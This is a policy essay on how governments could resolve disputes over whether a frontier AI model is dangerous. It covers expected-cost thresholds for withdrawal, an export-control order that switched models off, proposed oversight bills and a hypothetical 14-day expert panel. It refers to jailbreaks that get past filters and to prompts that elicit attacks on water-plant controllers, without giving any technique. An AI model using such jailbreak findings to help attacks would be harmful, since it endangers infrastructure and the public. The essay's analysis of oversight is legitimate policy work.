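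That margin shrinks quickly as the stakes rise. If the error costs $100 billion, haste is justified only if it raises the error rate by less than about half a percentage point, and no new panel could measure its own error rate that precisely. So speed is easiest to defend for claims that a test can settle clearly, such as whether a prompt gets past a filter, and for errors that a lab can correct by switching the model off again.

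### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that withdrawing a model stops the harm. Once a lab has published a model's weights, withdrawal prevents very little, so the decision to withhold it has to come before release. If publishing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm in total, holding it back for an 18-day review is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 1.8 per cent, provided the review would catch the danger.

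Nobody knows the inputs well either. There are too few past disputes to show how often such claims are true, and the estimate of *D* can decide the answer on its own. With *C* still at $10 million, the threshold is 33 per cent if *D* is $20 million and 1 per cent if *D* is $990 million. Each side will be tempted to choose the figure that suits it. The formula can still show whether the two sides disagree about the probability or the stakes.

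It also leaves out a cost that arises even when the danger is real. The June order "ended up hurting cyber defenders" because they lost the same tool as the attackers, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Suppose defenders lose $40 million worth of protection a day whether or not the claim is true, on top of the other costs. Withdrawal then makes sense only when *p* exceeds 25 per cent, so at 20 per cent the model should stay available. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the argument about defenders may therefore matter more than the argument about the jailbreak.

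### Measures short of a shutdown

A partial measure can have a lower expected cost than either withdrawing the model or leaving it fully available. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of the harm and costs a tenth as much as withdrawal. At *p* = 20 per cent, without the extra loss to defenders, its expected cost is $4.6 million a day, compared with $8 million for withdrawal. The filter is the best of the three options whenever *p* is between about 0.6 and 32 per cent. But if it stops only half the harm, withdrawal is better once *p* exceeds about 9 per cent. The dispute may be about how well the filter works, so the filter needs a quick independent test before anyone relies on it.

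Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes matching the measure to the problem:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Patch it and monitor use |
| Moderate help to attackers | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
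| An acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation across agencies |

This is much better than a choice between doing nothing and a global shutdown, but the two sides in June would have put the same jailbreak on different rows. An interim decision-maker would have to pick a row before knowing who was right, and the formula helps with that choice.

Restricting a model to known users keeps it available to defenders. The government did this with Mythos 5 on 26 June, after the Commerce Department assessed the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor reported that the permission also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Mythos 5 had only ever gone to vetted organisations,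 so officials could probably have kept it available to most of them from the first night.

Tighter filters suit a public model with millions of unvetted users. A new filter takes time to train, but a lab can often make an existing one stricter immediately. Fable 5 already diverted suspicious requests to an older model, so Anthropic might have diverted every request about software flaws while it worked on a better fix. Programmers would have had a worse tool for a few weeks, but most other users would have noticed little.

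Monitoring disrupts users least, but it also gives them the least protection because it catches an attacker only after the attack has begun. It makes most sense when *p* is low and the lab can recognise the disputed technique in its logs. The lab could also check the logs to see whether anyone was using the technique, which would help both sides estimate *D*.

Any of these measures, including a full shutdown, can have an expiry date. Officials then have to make their case again to keep the restriction, whereas under an open-ended order the lab has to persuade them to lift it. Rasser proposes that a temporary order lapse if the government misses its deadlines, including a 30-day deadline for a written finding.

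### The letter that switched off Fable 5

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

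Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, can require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The rule sets no time limit and doesn't require the office to explain the risk. A company can apply for a licence, but officials start with a presumption of refusal.

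The letter went well beyond those countries to cover foreigners everywhere "until further notice", and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. It is also doubtful that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights or the code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

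Lutnick also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with that power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what evidence officials had, whether Anthropic had seen it, and what would persuade officials to lift the order.

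According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when members asked whether his office had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. If the centre did think highly of Fable 5's original safeguards, as Anthropic says, the department should be able to show how it got from that assessment to a worldwide restriction.

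### What notice and review a company can expect

A company that receives such a letter can appeal within the department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives it 45 days to file and provides for a decision, with written reasons, within "a reasonable time". The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the official hearing the case suspends it. That official is the under secretary, Kessler, so an appeal in June would have required him to review a letter signed by his own boss.

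Officials did not accuse Anthropic of planning to break export rules, yet it received fewer protections than companies suspected of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security can cut off a suspected company's exports without a hearing through a temporary denial order, but it has to publish the order, describe the expected violation and explain why it didn't hold a hearing first. The order lasts at most 180 days unless officials renew it. The company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the under secretary then has five to decide. On that timetable, an appeal filed on Monday 15 June would have produced a recommendation by 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls.

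Courts can do little to correct factual mistakes in export-control decisions. The U.S. Code exempts these decisions, with narrow exceptions, from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) concerned a Chinese spinning mill that the department had put on an export blacklist for using forced labour, which the mill denied. The appeals court in Washington held that a challenger must show that officials plainly broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Showing an ordinary legal error or a mistaken finding of fact is not enough. The judges also give officials extra deference on national security, and have compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a last desperate throw in American football.

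Under that test, Anthropic could have proved that the jailbreak was harmless and still lost. Its better argument would have been that prompting a model isn't an export, but even then, showing that the department had misread its own law would not have been enough. The mill lost its request for an injunction almost two years after the department blacklisted it.

The constitutional right to due process may offer more. In 2014 the same appeals court ruled on a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its American wind-farm projects on national security grounds. The court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. But that company owned property it had to give up, and it is unclear whether a lab has a comparable right to serve foreign users. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the due-process risk of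 a system of government approval for AI models negligible, though they advise lawmakers to specify what a lab is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A lab already selling its model would have a stronger claim than one still waiting for approval. The spinning mill also made a due-process claim, but it was not decided on appeal.

Short orders can also end before any judge rules. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled. Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. In an earlier dispute over arms exports, the State Department stopped refusing a company's licences while the company's appeal was pending, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the case as moot. Judges sometimes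 still hear cases about short-lived orders that are likely to recur. Legion's case might have qualified because Lutnick threatened to reimpose controls, but nobody made that argument.

### Acting first and explaining later

Officials who learn of a serious attack on a Friday evening can't hold a hearing before they act. With *p* at 20 per cent and the original figures, keeping the model up for three days while they arranged one would cost an expected $114 million, compared with $24 million for switching it off for that time. Publishing full reasons could also show attackers which safeguard had failed. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, defended the June order as a last resort against a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

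Nobody has to notice when a fast decision is wrong. Officials would take the blame for an attack but don't bear the losses from a needless shutdown, so they have reason to overestimate both *p* and *D*. They can also use an unreviewed power for other purposes. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the supposedly voluntary early-access process in the June executive order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Some labs and their partners may also stop reporting jailbreaks if a report can take a product off the market overnight.

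The argument for acting quickly is strong on the first day but much weaker by the eighteenth, when testers have had time to compare models and officials have had time to write down what they fear. It would make sense to let officials keep a model off without outside approval for about three days. On the invented figures, a mistaken shutdown would cost $30 million over three days, compared with $180 million over 18. To keep the model off for longer, officials should have to give the lab their claim and as much of the evidence as secrecy allows, and persuade someone outside the department that *p* is still above the threshold.

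## What procedures have been proposed for AI, and how would one run day by day?

If officials had to persuade someone outside their own department before they could keep a model off the market for weeks, Congress would have to choose that person. Most current proposals for overseeing AI labs don't make that choice. They would produce more and better evaluations, but the government would still decide what an evaluation meant if the lab disagreed. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, provides for a hearing, but the commerce secretary would both issue the order and act as judge.

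### Proposals for more evaluation

Labs currently choose the outside firms that assess their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from labs that opt in, and assign auditors to labs.

Unusually good evidence supports this design. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment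 tested these changes together, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating a smoke reading is also much easier than repeating a judgment about misalignment.

The clearinghouse's fee is optional, so a lab that expects a bad audit can stay out. None of the plan's four recommendations covers what happens when a lab or the government rejects an auditor's findings.

In October the Federation of American Scientists published a separate plan to bring outside assessors into the testing under EO 14409. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres work under government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, but involving them would still add time and cost. Cleared federal agencies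 would keep the final say. The main objection is that the assessors would depend on the Defense Department, which spent months in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so Anthropic would have good reason to doubt their neutrality.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private overseers compete for the labs' business. A commission of officials and outside experts would license the overseers. A lab that signed up with one would have a yearly audit and gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users do with its models. If the commission revoked an overseer's licence for negligence, every lab that the overseer had certified would lose this protection. This rule is meant to discourage labs from choosing the most lenient overseer.

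Ball doesn't specify who would pay the overseers, but the labs presumably would. The labs would also choose their overseers, as the factories in Gujarat did. The threat of revocation might keep the overseers honest, but a commission could hesitate to impose a penalty that would also hurt well-behaved labs.

Critics have also complained that private auditors would only check labs against the labs' own safety plans. Ball called this criticism legitimate in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that also disclosed he was about to join OpenAI. He replied that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the labs are best placed to try. That may be true, but checking a lab against its own plan doesn't help when the government objects to the plan.

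The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require labs with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo outside audits. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which the draft refers to by its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license the auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the centre would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, plus fees from auditors and labs. It could also pay experts more than the usual government scale allows. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections to another provision, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. The summary lists fines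 and injunctions for labs that break the rules, but it does not mention a hearing to decide whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI has argued for a stronger federal testing centre. With more staff and money, the centre could test a disputed claim in days, but it would not be neutral while it belonged to the department that issues the orders.

Without waiting for a law, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

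### Bills that would let the government stop a model

A House bill in July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported. Senate negotiators were working on a similar power by September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were under discussion a month after the November elections:

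- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the labs use or release them. The commerce secretary could block a release. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab could release an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing.
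- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use private verifiers, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three proposals would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. A lab that objected would probably have to argue its case first to the department that had blocked its model.

Of the proposed procedures, the MONITOR Act's is the most like FDA drug approval. The White House was considering that approach in May, when Lyons (2026) attacked it in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons argues that a certificate of safety would give false reassurance, because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks measurable, whereas a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs in ways that even its developer can't predict.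 Lyons also argues that the cost of certification would hurt start-ups more than established labs.

The first point is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe, but a much weaker one against ruling on a narrow question, such as whether one jailbreak outperforms the best public models on a fixed set of tasks. The second point depends on who has to apply, and a law could cover only the biggest labs. Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish failures. But in June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had policed itself well, and a lawsuit over harm would have come only after an attack.

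Drug-style approval would at least produce a decision on each model. But the model would stay off the market until the agency decided, so the agency would have little reason to hurry.

### The FRONTIER Act's hearing

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, sets out the most detailed dispute procedure in any of these proposals:

1. The commerce secretary issues a provisional order against a model that appears to present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The lab gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
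2. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing.
3. The secretary must give the lab all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The decision is due within 30 days of the lab's request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To replace it, the secretary has to issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.
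5. Only then can the lab challenge the order in court, except on constitutional grounds.

This would have been a big improvement on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no evidence and had no expiry date, but it is still slow. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the night of the shutdown, its answer would have been due on 12 July, 12 days after the government lifted the controls. The secretary could appoint a hearing officer, but nobody outside the department would have examined the evidence by then.

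The bill's definitions would also decide part of the argument in advance. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts towards catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available". The bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but not if the other source is also an AI model. Anthropic couldn't have used that exclusion in June, because its main defence was that older and rival models could find the same flaws. Its lawyers would have had to argue that help from a public model is "publicly available". Congress should settle in the text whether it is, because otherwise the question will come up in the first hearing.

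### Fourteen days, assembled from tested parts

The procedure below is an illustration. Other bodies have used most of its parts, but nobody has run the whole sequence, and six days is very little time for testing.

| Day | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government sends the lab a written claim and its evidence | FDA boards of inquiry, where officials had to file unfavourable documents too |
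| 2 | A clerk draws three judges from a standing roster | British nominating bodies' lists, and the aspartame board, with a member from each side's list |
| 4 | Both sides settle a list of agreed facts and a test | Mazur's exchange of written claims in the power-line dispute |
| 10 | Testers report, and each side has 48 hours to comment | GAO's practice of printing agencies' comments |
| 14 | The panel publishes a finding, with reasons and any dissent | The surveyors' 14-day procedure for small claims, and the NRC's rule that an objection travels with the document |
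| Later | The finding stands while a fuller review hears new evidence | British construction adjudication |

Suppose a lab called Larkfield releases a model called Heron. A week later, government testers find a prompt that gets Heron to write attacks on the controllers that run water-treatment plants. On Monday, day 0, the commerce secretary orders Larkfield to block public access to Heron. The order comes with a two-page claim that, with this prompt, Heron can write working attacks that no other public model can. Larkfield gets the prompt under seal.

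Labs nominated ten of the 30 experts on the roster, government agencies nominated ten, and universities and scientific societies nominated the other ten. On Wednesday a clerk draws one name from each group. One of the three worked for Larkfield last year and withdraws, so the clerk draws a replacement.

By Thursday the secretary's three days of emergency power have run out, and the panel has to rule on the interim measure. The panel has seen little evidence so far. It lets Heron return for ordinary use but keeps blocking all requests about industrial control software.

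On Friday, day 4, the two sides agree that the prompt works but disagree about how much it adds to what public models can already do. They settle on 100 simulated attacks, half chosen by each side, and give Heron and the three best public models the same number of attempts. The government's claim stands if Heron succeeds at 15 or more tasks beyond the best public model's total, and fails if the gap is 5 or less. On Sunday Larkfield installs a new filter, and the panel adds the filtered version of Heron to the test.

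| Version tested | Tasks solved out of 100 | Gap over the best public model |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 24 | – |
| Heron as released | 41 | 17 |
| Heron with the new filter | 27 | 3 |

On day 14 the judges rule unanimously that the government was right about Heron as released, but they split two to one on the filtered version. The majority applies the agreed rule, under which a gap of 3 tasks defeats the claim. The third judge dissents because the testers had only four days to attack the new filter and real attackers will have months. There is also a margin of error of about 12 tasks, so the true gap could be as large as 15.

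The secretary restores full access but asks Larkfield to log requests about control software. She also appeals the second finding. A new team spends the next month trying to get past the filter while Heron stays available.

The procedure looks better in this example than it would in some other disputes, because a computer can simulate a water plant. To find out whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, testers would need people working in a laboratory, probably for months. There is no agreed test for misalignment. In those cases the judges should say on day 4 that no 14-day test would settle the claim, and the outcome would then depend on the interim rule and the burden of proof.

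### Finding judges with no stake

Most people who could judge Heron in two weeks work for a lab, used to work for one, or might want to. Ball suggests requiring overseers' staff to sell their shares in labs, barring people who recently worked in the industry from overseers' boards, and capping the percentage of staff with industry experience. These rules are sensible, but Ball offers no evidence that they work.

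Higher pay would help with recruitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that a federally funded research centre can recruit from the same pool as industry, which ordinary government offices struggle to do.

Labs and agencies should nominate judges before they know which disputes will arise, and a random draw should decide who hears each one. In disputes between investors and governments, each side usually appoints one arbitrator. The Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined 34 dissents by such appointees and found that nearly all favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. The aspartame board's unanimous verdict shows that judges from opposing lists can agree, but the investment cases suggest that such agreement is unreliable. Even with a random draw, a lab could nominate people who favour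 labs in general, so a third of the roster comes from elsewhere.

A cooling-off period would stop judges from taking a job with a lab soon after ruling on its model. There is good evidence of the problem. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the board that inspects auditors, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle charges that partly concerned those lists. An AI lab that hired a judge could learn the sealed test questions in the same way. There is less evidence that cooling-off periods solve the problem. A long one would also deter good candidates unless the panel paid them for the wait.

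Strict conflict-of-interest rules also require a long roster of experts. Suppose each expert has a 60 per cent chance of having a conflict or being unavailable at two days' notice. With ten experts in each group, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of the three groups can't supply a judge. With five in each group, the chance is about 22 per cent. The real risk is higher, because a dispute over one of the biggest labs would disqualify many experts at once.

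### Overload and delay

Either side could try to wear the other down. A lab might submit thousands of pages, and limits on length and a rule of one claim per case would help with that. An agency might classify everything, so deadlines need consequences. The restriction should lapse if the government misses a deadline, and stay in place for as long as the lab refuses to hand over the model.

Several disputes could also be filed at the same time. If one test team handled four cases filed on the same day, it would deliver results on days 10, 16, 22 and 28. The panel would need spare testers under contract, and it would have to pay them even in a year with few disputes.

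A levy on every large lab could fund the panel. Each lab should pay the same whether or not it has a case before the panel, so that nobody appears to be buying a verdict. Labs in the FRONTIER Act's top tier have each spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a panel costing $30 million a year would equal less than 1 per cent of just one such lab's AI spending.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, where KPMG's recruits came from, already works this way. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on Congress for annual funding. *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, described the wider system of financial auditing as "relatively effective" and listed similar oversight boards among its ideas for AI. But the fee doesn't protect the board from being abolished. In 2025 the House voted to close it and give its work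 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the board survived only because the Senate dropped the plan.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit. That would give politicians less influence, but if contributions were voluntary, labs could stop paying after a ruling they disliked.

### A president who ignores the ruling

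The FRONTIER Act is meant to bind the White House. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the act's emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text, this limit applied to the president too, and a lab could sue over any order that bypassed the procedure. But a president could give a different reason for restricting a model. Lutnick's June letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the act cover any order based on what a model can do, whatever the stated reason.

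Fixed terms protect judges less than they once did. In May 2025, Trump fired the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and the next month he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have also weakened the independence of federal agencies. Congress could instead have the Government Accountability Office keep the roster, since the president alone can't dismiss its head.

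But that would limit the panel's power. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that GAO's head can't carry out executive functions, because Congress can remove him. In 2021 it ruled that a more senior official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges inside the executive branch. Congress would therefore probably have to choose between a binding panel that the president's appointees could overrule and an independent panel that could only give advice. A new federal court could avoid this problem but would be much harder to create.

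The independent panel is probably the better choice if officials have to respond to its findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't order anyone to act, but it publishes its recommendations. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. For a disputed AI model, officials could have 48 hours to reply. The panel shouldn't expect the same success rate, because officials would find it easier to reject its finding in a dispute with a lab they distrust than to refuse the board's advice after a crash.

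The reply would put little pressure on officials if outsiders could not read the finding. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that because the White House's testing framework is secret, outsiders must take the government's and the companies' word for the results. A panel could keep the exploit secret and still publish the claim, the scores, the judges' names and the dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's outside reactor committee already has a similar duty to publish.

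### Other countries

An American panel couldn't bind the European Commission, which might withdraw Heron from the EU market even after the panel cleared it. But the Commission could still use the panel's test results, particularly if European or British testers had helped produce them. Ball argues that private auditors would win foreign trust more easily than an American agency would, which seems plausible because many governments are wary of Washington.

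The Court of Arbitration for Sport shows that a fast tribunal can work across borders. During the Olympics it keeps a list of available arbitrators and aims to decide disputes within 24 hours. Athletes from every country must accept its authority to compete. Governments have no comparable reason to let a foreign panel decide what threatens their security, so an agreement to share test methods and results is more realistic than an international court.

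Foreign labs can also change the answer after the panel has ruled. If, a month later, a Chinese lab published a model that solved 40 of the 100 tasks, Heron's advantage would shrink from 17 tasks to 1. The panel could only run the test again, because no American order could recall the Chinese model.
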